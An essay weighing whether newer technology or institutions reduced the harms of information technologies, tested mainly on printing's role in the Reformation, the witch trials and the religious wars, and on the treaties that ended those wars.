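# Does history support fixing the harms of information technology with newer technology?

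## The claim and how history can test it

Information technologies are the tools people use to record, copy and send what they know, or what they want others to believe. The best known from the past six centuries include printing with movable type, cheap newspapers, radio, email and social media. People have blamed each of them for some harm, such as religious hatred, invented news, wartime propaganda, fraud or false rumours about elections. Some of those harms later shrank, and people disagree about why. One explanation is that inventors developed better technology, which fixed the problems the older technology had caused. Another is that laws, professional habits and organisations reduced the harms. The disagreement now matters in practice because some of the people who build and finance artificial intelligence (AI) expect better technology to fix its harms too.

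The technological account can be stated as a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that newer technology, not institutions, removed each harm. An institution here means a lasting set of rules, roles or organisations that people enforce, such as a treaty, a court, a regulator or a professional code. The weak claim is that institutions may have done a great deal to remedy the harms but would have failed without newer technology. Both claims concern a successor technology, meaning one that comes after the technology that did the harm and gets credit for reducing it. A government that believes the strong claim can leave the matter to engineers, but if it believes only the weak one, it has to pay for both engineers and a regulator.

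### Who claims what

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes closest to making the strong claim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that there is "no material problem – whether created by nature or by technology" that more technology cannot solve. He supports this with examples of problems and their solutions: the Green Revolution in farming for starvation, electric lighting for darkness, and vaccines for pandemics. The list includes the Internet as a solution to isolation, but no harm caused by an information technology. He also includes "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for policing abuse on its platforms, among the ideas he thinks have demoralised society for six decades.

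Even so, Andreessen does not hold the strong claim in full. He credits free markets as much as machines, and markets depend on contracts and property rights that somebody has to enforce. He also counts among his enemies institutions that were "vital and energetic and truth-seeking" in their youth but have since decayed, which suggests he thinks institutions once did some good. His claim is also limited to "material" problems. A failed harvest is plainly a material problem, but he does not say in the manifesto whether a libel or a religious panic is one.

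Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expressed the same optimism in 2019 when he told a journalist who asked about climate change that "you can invent your way out of any box". In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher, a philosopher with some sympathy for the optimists, treats the remark as a classic example of a range of views from weak to strong. Some treat technology as an elemental force that will rescue people from themselves, while others expect good results only if people work for them. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are indefensible but that a modest form, based on human agency, may be defensible.

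Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a different sort of argument in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He granted that the printing press had helped people with bad intentions spread misinformation, as the Internet did and as AI might, but said the benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with the risks. This is a judgement about the balance of good and bad, which is how Danaher defines optimism in general. It leaves open what ended the harms of print, or whether anything did. LeCun came closer to claiming that technology cures such harms when he credited AI with Facebook's progress against hate speech, and again when he attributed the safety of airliners to "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers had died in this process of trial and error. LeCun's explanation also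 leaves out the work of governments, which licensed the aircraft and investigated the crashes.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published his own version of techno-optimism a month after Andreessen's. He thinks that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, but that this doesn't happen by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public worry about the climate had moved companies and governments to pay for the research. This is the weak claim, in which institutions choose the direction of technology, and Buterin has built on it a programme called d/acc for speeding up defensive technology. But his evidence comes from pollution, which instruments can measure in the air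 and which did its damage slowly enough for people to respond. The harm from lies in print or on the radio might be harder to measure or build up faster.

Few people, if any, defend the strong claim consistently. It persists mostly in the habit of pairing a problem in history with a later invention and leaving out the years in between.

The institutional account also has advocates. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare today's AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies, and note that in each earlier case further institutions arose to temper the effects. For print they name editors, peer review and libel laws, and for markets and governments they name examples such as election law and deposit insurance. They say these institutions "had varied effectiveness and required continual revision", and stress that creating them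 took long, deliberate effort. But they give this history only a few sentences in a short article about AI, and do not try to show that any one of these institutions caused the harm to fall.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues the point at greater length in his book *Nexus* (2024). He criticises a "naive view" that the antidote to error is more and better information, as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises it. His main example is the European witch hunts, which print helped to fuel. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats the book's observation that Copernicus's 1543 treatise on the motions of the planets sold far fewer copies than *The Hammer of Witches*, a 1486 manual that became an international bestseller. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, Harari writes that "in a completely free information fight, truth tends to lose",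 and that only costly "self-correcting mechanisms" that reward truth-telling can tilt the balance towards truth.

The sales comparison shows less than it seems to. Copernicus wrote for mathematicians, so a small readership was to be expected, and the sales of a book about witches do not explain why the witch trials later ended. Harari's "naive view" also differs slightly from the strong claim. Someone could agree that more information does not drive out error and still expect better filters or better ways of checking sources to do so.

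### The technological fix

The hope that an invention can spare people the work of reform is older than any of these writers. Its usual name is the "technological fix", a term that Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces to 1965 and to Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A technological fix is a device or technique that reduces a social problem without first changing people's motives or the rules they live under.

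Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that hurt others, so solving it directly requires persuading or forcing all of them to change. Building a reactor or a rocket takes far fewer decisions, so he asked how often engineers could turn a social problem into a technical one. Reformers wanted Californians to use less water, but he proposed desalinating seawater instead. He also pointed out that people need motivation every day to use the contraceptive pill but only once to use an intra-uterine device. He even suggested that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious teaching had, because it frightened leaders whom nobody had managed to make good.

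On closer inspection, these examples also involve institutions. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a lecture given earlier the same year, Weinberg (1966) reported that the Indian government was supplying five million intra-uterine devices a year in the hope of cutting annual births from 20 million to 13 million, and that some economists favoured paying women to accept them. Without the state programme, the device would have very little effect. Weinberg also praised the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would reduce traffic deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. That year, the United States Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for cars. Both are mixed remedies, which rely on a technology and an institution.

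Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes "tend to be incomplete and metastable", holding only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. He agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought technology could give reformers more options and more time. Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", thus held something close to the weak claim. His forecasts also give reason for caution. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would be built on many of the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but they were not.

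In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for telling a promising technological fix from a hopeless one. They developed the rules by asking why research had greatly improved vaccination but done little for the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the three rules.

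Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must itself embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine meets this rule because it works inside the body, so it protects a child even in a health system they call "notoriously dysfunctional". Knowledge about reading has to pass through training, incentives and school organisation before it reaches a pupil, and it can go wrong at any of those points. The second rule is that people must be able to judge the technology's effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccination has always had opponents, but its results are hard to dispute, whereas no theory of reading has remained dominant. The third rule is that research does the most good when it improves an existing standard technical core, which vaccine makers have had for more than two centuries. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz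 later recast the rules as a formal procedure for screening technologies within a wider process of policy-making.

According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson argue that doctors, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate only because the vaccine's benefit is clear. A technology that passes the three tests makes these institutions' job easier but does not make them unnecessary.

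### Harms on which people agree, and harms on which they do not

The second rule is the hardest to meet for information technologies. Weinberg said in his lecture that the H-bomb "either goes off or it doesn't". The result is less clear when a government suppresses a pamphlet or a platform attaches a warning to a post, because readers disagree about whether a lie was corrected or a truth was silenced.

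Buterin's distinction between cyber defence and info defence fits this difficulty well. He uses "cyber defence" for protection where reasonable people readily agree who the attacker is, as when a thief breaks into somebody's digital wallet or a gang floods a website with traffic until it collapses. "Info defence" is protection where people do not agree, and his main example is fact-checking. Fraud falls somewhere between, because what counts as a scam is more open to argument than what counts as a break-in, but less so than a political controversy. Buterin thinks info defence has to be more collective, because a tool can only sort true from false by drawing on the judgement of a large group of people.

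Combined with Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, this distinction leads to a prediction that history could contradict. Newer technologies should do well against cyber harms but poorly, or only with much institutional help, against info harms. The line between the two moves, which complicates the test. When a legislature defines a practice as fraud, or a profession comes to regard it as disgraceful, people may stop arguing about who was at fault. An institution can thus turn a problem of info defence into one of cyber defence, and a technology that then solves it will seem to have needed less institutional help than it did.

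### Four questions for every case

A fair test has to put the same questions to each technology, or the two sides will simply swap favourite anecdotes.

The first thing to establish is whether the older technology caused the harm at all, since otherwise there is nothing for a newer one to fix. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on choices and circumstances. A printing press necessarily makes large numbers of identical copies possible, but it did not have to split the Catholic Church. They argue that the split also depended on translations into everyday languages and on princes who protected the reformers. They add that one technology can have different effects in different places. The telegraph sped up the news, and in the commodity markets it gave rise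 to modern speculation. Whether the telegraph did harm is therefore too vague a question to answer, and it is better to ask whether it caused a particular harm in a particular place.

The next question is whether the harm fell, which is seldom easy to answer. The number of lies in circulation, the number of people who believed them and the number who were harmed by them can move in different directions. Public alarm also changes independently and may fade while the harm continues. A historian therefore needs a count of something, or at least a description of the same thing at two dates.

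The third question, which decides between the strong and weak claims, is what each part of the remedy would have done alone. We can answer it only by comparing cases. Sometimes the law arrived decades before the device, or the device reached two countries and only one had the law. If the harm declined where no successor technology had yet appeared, both the weak and strong claims fail for that case. If the technology spread and the harm persisted until a court or a treaty intervened, only the strong claim is in doubt. The result depends heavily on which comparison is chosen. Danaher makes a similar complaint about definitions of optimism that compare the present with worlds that might have been, because there are many such worlds, some better and some worse, and the verdict changes with the one selected.

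Finally, a remedy may work and still cost more money than it saves or take away more freedom than it protects. It may also merely displace the harm, moving it to another channel or another victim. For centuries, Weinberg wrote, engineers had relieved water shortages with aqueducts, "stealing water from someone else" who was too poor or too weak to prevent it. Measuring only the receiving city would have missed the harm to those who lost their water.

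### Is a scientific journal a technology?

All this assumes that people can tell technologies from institutions, which is not always possible in borderline cases such as peer review, in which specialists examine a manuscript before a journal prints it. Farrell and colleagues list journals and peer review among the "new cultural technologies" on which formal science depended, and a few paragraphs later they list peer review among the institutions that moderated the effects of print. They list it as both because they follow Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of organisations, in regarding institutions as technologies of a sort. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi define a social technology as a systematic way to reorganise relationships among people, and they include bureaucracies, markets and even democracy.

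Their usage suits their purpose, which is to understand what AI does to a society, but it would ruin a test of the strong claim. If a court counts as a technology, then so does every other remedy, and the claim becomes true by definition and gives no guidance on what to build.

A more useful way to distinguish technology from institutions is by whether a remedy depends on enforcement. A press prints identical pages whatever its owner believes and whether or not anyone supervises him, whereas refereeing stops when editors no longer send manuscripts out. By that standard, a scientific journal is a mixed remedy. The press and the postal service are the technology, the duties of editors and referees are the institution, and it makes sense to ask what either would have achieved without the other. Some hybrids are harder to separate. An algorithm that ranks corrections by volunteers' votes is software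 built on a custom, and it is useless if the volunteers stop voting.

### The trouble with famous cases

Printing, newspapers, radio, email and social media come to mind more readily than the photocopier or the fax machine because each is associated with something dramatic. A list made this way exaggerates how often information technologies cause great harm, and it also distorts the history of cures. People tend to start the story at the worst moment, and extreme conditions usually ease somewhat whatever anybody does, so people may give the next invention or law credit it doesn't deserve. Harms that people merely got used to drop out of the discussion because they produce no story of a cure.

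The five cases are also not independent. Newspapers depended on the printing press, and governments already had the press in mind when they regulated broadcasting. No one could calculate from these cases how often newer technology fixes the harms of older technology. But they can still test the strong claim, because it covers every harm, and one well-documented harm that institutions reduced before any successor technology arrived is enough to refute it.

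### How an accident of geography can stand in for an experiment

The other obstacle is that two things can occur together without the first causing the second. Suppose that towns with many radio sets had more violence than towns with few. The broadcasts may have caused the violence, but angry people may also have bought more radios, or large towns may have had more of both. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by handing out radios by lottery, but a historian cannot. A historian can instead look for a natural experiment, which is a study that uses an accident of geography or history in place of the lottery.

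Suppose a station broadcasts hateful speeches across a region, and a ridge happens to block the signal to half of the villages. The station reaches 60 per cent of households in the open villages and 20 per cent in the sheltered ones. Each year the open villages suffer nine attacks per thousand residents, and the sheltered ones suffer seven. The ridge has reduced the share of households reached by 40 percentage points and attacks by two per thousand. Dividing the second difference by the first gives 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. If attacks rise at a constant rate with the share of households reached, a village where everyone could listen would suffer five more attacks per thousand residents each year than one where nobody could.

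Economists call the ridge an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushes people towards or away from the technology for reasons unconnected with the outcome. Keen listeners may differ in character from reluctant ones, so the method instead compares places where reception differed because of the ridge, whose position had nothing to do with anyone's politics.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the ridge changes listening by a large amount. If the gap had been two percentage points instead of forty, the calculation would have divided by 0.02, multiplying any stray difference between the villages by fifty. The second assumption, which is harder to defend, is that the ridge affects violence only through the radio. Ridges also keep out roads, traders and soldiers, any of which might change the number of attacks, and no statistical test can fully rule this out. To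 reduce the risk, researchers compare villages of similar height and remoteness, and check whether the two groups had similar levels of violence before the station began broadcasting. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people whose listening depended on the ridge. It also misses any effect the broadcasts had on the whole country at once, for example by changing what the government dared to do.

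Natural experiments like these can help show whether a technology caused a harm, because signals fade with distance and new machines reach some towns before others. They are much harder to find for remedies, because a libel law or a peace treaty usually takes effect across a whole territory on the same day, leaving no unaffected places within it for comparison. For most institutions, historians therefore have to rely on dates, contrasts between countries and what people wrote at the time, which is weaker than the best evidence about harm.

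## Did printing cause religious war? 1450 to 1650

Johann Gutenberg, a goldsmith from Mainz, built Europe's first press with movable type around 1450. Within fifty years, 60 of the continent's 100 largest cities had a press. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught at Wittenberg, circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the Catholic Church. His protest grew into the Protestant Reformation, which split western Christianity. For more than a century afterwards, Catholics and Protestants fought each other in France, the Low Countries, Britain and the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories under an elected emperor. Over the same period, courts executed tens of thousands of people as witches.

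The question of whether printing caused religious war involves three separate claims, though people often tell the first two as one story. The first is that printing helped the Reformation succeed, and the second is that the Reformation caused wars. The third is that printed books led directly to killing, because readers learned from them who their enemies were and what to do with them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, printing may have helped Luther succeed even if princes would have gone to war without him. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

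### From the press to the Reformation

Print gave Luther an audience that no earlier critic of the Church had reached. His 30 publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies, according to figures from the historian Lewis Spitz cited in the working paper *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012). Pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap and easy to hide, reached much of that audience. The historian Hans-Joachim Köhler estimated that some ten million copies of pamphlets were printed between 1518 and 1530. In Köhler's sample of about 5,000 editions, Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, counted 904 by Luther, most of them in German rather than Latin. At an average run of 1,250 copies, Luther's editions in the sample alone would come to more than 1.1 million copies.

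Most people could not read, but pedlars called out the titles to attract buyers, and somebody in the crowd could usually read the text aloud. People who only looked at the pictures could see the pope mocked in woodcuts on single sheets. Printers seldom sent their stock far because transport was expensive. There was no copyright, so a printer in the next city would reprint the text instead.

The dates fit less well with the idea that printing caused religious war, because the press had existed for more than sixty years before Luther's protest. The technology itself did not favour either side. For most of those years the Church was one of the printers' best customers. *Print and the Reformation* reports that half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, liturgies and devotional works. The Church also printed the indulgences that Luther attacked, which were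 certificates promising relief from punishment for sin.

Rubin compared cities to find out whether print made a difference. Across Europe, cities with a press were, if anything, slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without one. In German-speaking lands, by contrast, 70 per cent of the leading printing centres of the 1470s had become Protestant by 1530, compared with about a third of all cities there. Neither comparison is strong evidence of print's effect, because large, literate and self-governing towns may have attracted both printers and reforming preachers.

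Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg and his assistants set up the first workshops, and printing spread outwards from Mainz. Rubin argues that being near Mainz should not have affected a city's religion except through printing. Using this method, the working paper estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), put the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more. On the 1530 estimate, a city that had a one in five chance of turning Protestant without a press would have had about a seven in ten chance with one.

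Zhao doubts that the method can support them. By 1480 printers were at work in more than 120 cities, so distance from Mainz can hardly have determined which cities had a press twenty years later. Zhao also demonstrated a statistical problem with a similar instrument, distance from Wittenberg. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that cities near Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant. Zhao reran his calculation, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places, and 24 of them also gave statistically significant results. Nearness to Rome appeared to favour Protestantism more than three times as strongly as nearness to Wittenberg, which is absurd. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point will pick up some of the pattern. Zhao did not rerun Rubin's own regressions in this way, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on the 52 points,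 though they do not show that the press had no effect.

Some of the other evidence does not depend on Mainz. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) looked at how many printers were competing in a city instead of whether it had a press. Many cities had only one firm, and books were extremely expensive to trade between cities, according to an LSE article on the research, so a local monopolist had considerable control over what people could buy. Dittmar and Seabold found that competition predicted what printers published, and that cities with more Protestant printing were more likely to change their institutions. Competition might have been a sign of an open-minded town, so they also looked at what happened after printers died, since a death changes the number of rivals for reasons unrelated to the townspeople's beliefs. The relationships held. Competition mattered most where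 city governments had the least independence from feudal lords.

Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini's *A time to print, a time to reform* uses the spread of mechanical clocks to study how printing affected the Reformation. Towns with a clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism. The analysis suggests clocks affected religion mostly indirectly, but towns that could pay for a clock probably differed from their neighbours in other ways.

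Zhao's pamphlet data suggest a different reading of all these results, because Luther's ideas crossed the Empire so quickly that few cities can have lacked them. When printers in several cities issued the same work, those more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg were on average only about a month behind those closer in. By the time the first territory formally adopted the new faith, in about 1525, 27 cities had printed Luther's pamphlets. If nearly everyone had access to the arguments, access cannot explain why Nuremberg accepted the Reformation and Cologne, a major printing centre, did not. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni 2010) attributes the difference to rulers' calculations, since breaking with Rome was legally risky but became safer once a powerful neighbour had done it.

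This would make the press important in a way that comparisons between cities cannot show. Such comparisons measure only effects that differed from city to city, and the main effect of print may have been to bring the same quarrel to all of them at once.

Many historians are still reluctant to give the press so much credit. Rubin quotes Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, two pioneers of the history of the book, who in 1958 dismissed as "ridiculous" the thesis that the Reformation was the child of the press. Robert Scribner later argued that the new ideas spread mostly by word of mouth and from the pulpit. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) points out that printed sheets do nothing "sitting in a room by themselves". People also had to make the paper, carry the books along roads and rivers, and teach customers to read. Drimmer is criticizing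 a slogan that AI promoters use to praise the press, but her argument applies equally to people who blame the press for religious war.

In 1415, when the authorities at Konstanz burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, Europe had paper, roads and travelling merchants but no printing press. His followers took control of much of Bohemia but won few territories outside it. Luther's movement spread much further a century later. Literacy had risen and the politics had changed by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference in reach is hard to explain without the press.

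### From the Reformation to war

*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ 2017) lists 424 battles, dating from 1522 to 1654, in the nine European wars of religion that the historian David Trim identifies. The fighting first broke out in Germany in the decade after Luther's protest. It rose steeply around 1555, eased between about 1585 and 1615, and peaked in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. The timing suggests that the Reformation played some part in the fighting. But the list includes only battles from wars that historians had already classed as religious, so we cannot use it to establish whether religion was the cause.

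The alliances are a better guide, and they often crossed religious lines. In 1546 the Catholic emperor Charles V went to war against a league of Lutheran princes. Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran duke, was one of his most useful allies. Maurice wanted his cousin's lands and title, and he gained them by the alliance. In France, Henry II died in 1559 and left the throne to a fifteen-year-old, whom the great noble families competed to control. Some were Catholic and some Protestant, but they had been rivals before they differed over doctrine. In the Netherlands, the Spanish governor's plan for a ten per cent sales tax angered both Catholic and Protestant merchants.

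The Thirty Years' War was the most complicated of these wars. It began when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg king to defend both their churches and their own powers. Lutheran Saxony helped the Habsburgs crush them. Because the Habsburgs ruled on both sides of France, Catholic France later paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor, and in 1635 went to war itself with Catholic Spain. Estimates of the dead commonly run from about 4.5 million to 8 million. The range is wide because many parish registers have not survived and some of the people missing from ruined villages had fled. Hunger and disease killed far more people than combat did.

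Religion was still more than a pretext. A prince who turned Protestant could seize monasteries and their land, so the Reformation itself caused some of the quarrels over property. Religious differences also gave people a reason to distrust a settlement and to help strangers abroad who shared their faith. But religious division lasted throughout the period while the fighting stopped and started, so something else must have affected when rulers chose to fight.

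One such influence was the advance of Ottoman armies through the Balkans, which led to the siege of Vienna in 1529. The economist Murat Iyigun's *Luther and Suleyman* (2008) used data on violent conflicts from 1401 to 1700 and found that Protestant and Catholic forces fought each other less when the Ottomans were more active in Europe. In an earlier version that Salon (2007) quoted, each additional Ottoman engagement was associated with about 0.39 fewer conflicts among Europeans, who averaged about 1.5 a year. Iyigun put the total reduction at roughly 22 per cent. He argued, using a formal model in *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (2006), that rivals may suspend their hostilities, or even cooperate, when a stronger enemy appears.

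If the sultans preferred to attack while Christians were fighting each other, Ottoman campaigns would have coincided with more European conflict, and Iyigun's figures would understate how much the campaigns reduced it. His result fits badly with the idea that hatred stirred up by pamphlets drove the wars by itself, because that hatred did not disappear when the Ottomans attacked. The Ottoman threat, as well as printing, also helped Protestantism survive. Charles V needed the Lutheran princes' help against the Ottomans and made concessions to get it, which gave the new churches time to take root.

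### Print and the witch trials

In 1525 Luther published a pamphlet urging princes to kill rebellious peasants. The princes' armies were already defeating the rebels when it appeared, so it can hardly have caused the campaign. Much wartime propaganda also appeared after the fighting it encouraged had begun. The witch trials are a better test of whether books led directly to deaths, because a book with instructions for the killing was published decades before most of it took place.

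Belief in witches was much older than print, but medieval churchmen mostly discouraged prosecutions, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a ruling to prevent them. Heinrich Kramer, a German friar and inquisitor who wanted witches prosecuted, wrote *The Hammer of Witches* after a failed trial in 1485. In *The book that taught us to think of witches as women*, Millar and Spinks (2026) say it fuelled 150 years of witch hunts. Kramer portrayed witches as a conspiracy in league with the Devil rather than a few village sorcerers. He urged ordinary judges, as well as the Church's inquisitors, to hunt them, and told them to allow torture, hearsay and indefinite detention. Nuremberg's city council was consulting the book by 1489, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

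A team of sociologists tested the book's influence on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. They recorded when and where printers issued the 28 known editions and when each city held its first trial. When the number of editions printed in the previous ten years rose from about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would start trying witches rose by about 30 per cent. The starting odds were low. If a city had one chance in 200 of holding its first trial in a given year, a 30 per cent rise would make that about 1.3 in 200. The researchers call the association modest and suggest that better data on where copies ended up would reveal a stronger one.

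The result warrants more caution than the researchers give it, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. Anything else that changed across the Empire at the same time could have produced it. Distance from the printing cities is a sharper test because it varies from one city to another, but the researchers found no relationship between distance and prosecutions. They explain this by saying that books travel easily, which is plausible, but the evidence then depends on timing, and the timing fits poorly. Printers issued about half of the editions by 1520 and the rest from 1574 onwards, whereas prosecutions started to climb steeply around 1555. The later editions may have met a demand that already existed.

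The example of neighbours seems to have mattered more than the book. Cities were more likely to start trials when places nearby had recently started them. Cities with ties to the best-connected trading cities also had far higher odds of starting trials, although this estimate needs some caution because it draws on several overlapping measures of trade. Cities in the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns, had 82 per cent lower odds than others. They were far from where the book was printed, and their merchant governments may have been less willing to suspend the normal rules of evidence.

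Leeson and Russ offer a rival explanation, in which print plays little part and witch trials were a form of advertising. Where Catholics and Protestants competed for the same population, each church could win loyalty by showing that it could protect people from the Devil. In 1628, for example, the Protestants of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were doing so. Leeson and Russ gathered records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and used battles between the churches to measure how hard they competed. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people being tried, or about 3 per cent after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Trials had no such association with battles one or two decades later, which is what one would expect if the fighting came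 first. Trials dropped sharply around 1650, when a peace settlement fixed which territories belonged to which church, although printing continued.

Their theory fits Italy well, where printers had been busy since the 1470s and the Catholic Church had little competition. Italian courts tried about 50 people per million inhabitants, compared with nearly 1,400 in Germany. The theory fits two other countries in the same data less well. The Netherlands had 54 battles but tried only 369 people, while Switzerland had four battles and tried 9,796. Battles are a crude measure of competition for worshippers, and they also disrupt courts and harvests. Using much the same battle data, the sociologists found that confessional conflict raised the odds of a trial by one measure and lowered them by another.

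The two accounts are compatible, because judges could have learned a method from Kramer's book and had a motive to use it in the rivalry between the churches. In that case, print would have done the most harm where people already had a reason to use what they read.

### How much of the harm to charge to the press

The press contributed greatly to the Reformation's speed and reach, though nobody can reliably measure its effect. It contributed much less to the religious wars. Christians were already killing each other over doctrine before Gutenberg printed anything. Crusaders destroyed the Cathars of southern France in the thirteenth century, and Hus's followers fought off repeated invasions between 1419 and 1434. Rubin estimates that the effect of an early press on a city's religion had shrunk by almost half before the deadliest of the later wars began. He thinks politics, among other things,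 did more to determine which places stayed Protestant.

The link to printing is more direct for the witch trials, because a printed manual taught officials how to secure convictions. But the measured effect is modest, and Italy had presses without mass trials. The burnings and the wars were contingent consequences, in Qadri and colleagues' sense, because they also depended on rivalries among churches and princes. A better technology or a stricter law aimed only at print would have left those rivalries in place.

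The press also contributed to the wars. Without it, Luther's protest might have stayed mostly within one region, as Hus's did, and Europe's rulers would have had one less reason to fight.

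## How the wars of religion ended and how print came to be trusted

Religious war inside the Holy Roman Empire largely ended in 1648. Print was still unreliable then, because publishers passed on rumours they could not check, and printers pirated books and changed the text without asking the author. Readers came to trust print over the next century or so. Reliable print came too late to have caused the peace, so the end of the wars and the growth of trust in print need separate explanations.

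### Peace without agreement

In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, princes and cities agreed that each prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and could require his subjects to follow him or emigrate. They left open which church was right. *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* credits the usual Latin summary of the rule, *cuius regio, eius religio* (roughly, "whoever rules a territory chooses its religion"), to a law professor writing in 1586. People who left could sell their property first if they paid their back taxes and a fee for release from servile obligations, under a clause translated in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*. Everyone expected the arrangement to last only until Christians reunited, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*.

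RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* describes a long peace in the German lands that ended only when the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. France also had printing presses but could not make a settlement last, and it fought religious civil wars between 1562 and 1598. This suggests that a workable rule about who chose the religion mattered more than how much people printed. The comparison is imperfect, because France also had a weak monarchy and the German princes faced a threat from Ottoman armies.

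Augsburg eventually failed over questions its negotiators had avoided or left half settled. They gave Calvinists no protection, and several princes became Calvinist after 1555. They required any bishop who turned Protestant to resign, but Protestants took over bishoprics in northern Germany anyway. Catholics could outvote Protestants on such disputes in the imperial diet, the assembly of princes and cities. In 1608 a group of Protestant princes walked out of the diet. In 1629, in the middle of the Thirty Years' War, the emperor ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552.

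In 1598 Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes so that Catholics and Protestants could coexist in his kingdom. It gave Protestants freedom of conscience and the right to hold office and to worship publicly in certain places. It also set up special courts with Catholic and Protestant judges and left Protestants in control of some 200 towns, according to Infoplease's *Nantes, Edict of*. One article, as translated in Macmillan's *A French King Establishes Limited Religious Toleration*, allowed Protestant books to be printed and publicly sold only in places where Protestants could worship publicly.

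According to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*, the edict had 92 general articles and 56 secret ones, and Henry still officially hoped to restore a single faith. The Protestants' safety depended on their garrisons and on the king's goodwill. After more fighting in the 1620s, Louis XIII took away their fortresses. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, banished the pastors and forbade other Protestants to leave, though well over 100,000 escaped. No foreign power had signed the edict, so none had a legal right to object.

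### The rules of 1648

The Peace of Westphalia was harder for one ruler to cancel. It consisted of two treaties, one between the emperor and Sweden and the other between him and France, as the Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) explains. The treaty with Sweden, signed at Osnabrück, contained the religious settlement. In the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, the negotiators wrote that grievances between the two religious parties had "mainly been the cause and occasion of the present war". They addressed those grievances mostly with two rules, one about property and worship and the other about voting.

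The property rule assigned church property to whoever had held it on 1 January 1624, and historians call 1624 the normative year. The date was a compromise between Protestants, who had wanted to restore the position of 1618, before the war began, and Catholics, who preferred a later year, after their armies had recovered a great deal of land. Officials settling a claim to a monastery no longer had to decide whether its original seizure was legal. Suppose Protestants had seized an abbey in 1560 and the emperor's troops had returned it to the monks in 1630. The Protestants would get it back, because they had held it in 1624. If the troops had arrived in 1623, the monks would keep it. The holders would keep the property until the churches resolved their differences, or for ever if that never happened. Where Catholics and Lutherans shared a religious foundation, even their relative numbers had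 to stay as they were on that day in 1624.

The year 1624 also determined how people could worship. Lutherans with a Catholic ruler could continue to worship publicly if they had done so at any time that year. Those who had not could still pray at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Their ruler could not exclude them from guilds, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. A prince who converted could therefore no longer make his whole territory convert with him, so neighbours lost one of their main reasons to fear a change of ruler.

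The voting rule applied to the diet. Under majority voting, a Catholic majority could have won every religious dispute, and Protestants would have had little reason to accept the results. The treaty therefore required that whenever the members divided into a Catholic and a Protestant party, they settle the matter "by amicable agreement alone". Each party met separately and could veto any settlement, which often led to deadlock. In four cities with mixed populations, including Augsburg, the treaty similarly required Catholics and Protestants to share public offices equally.

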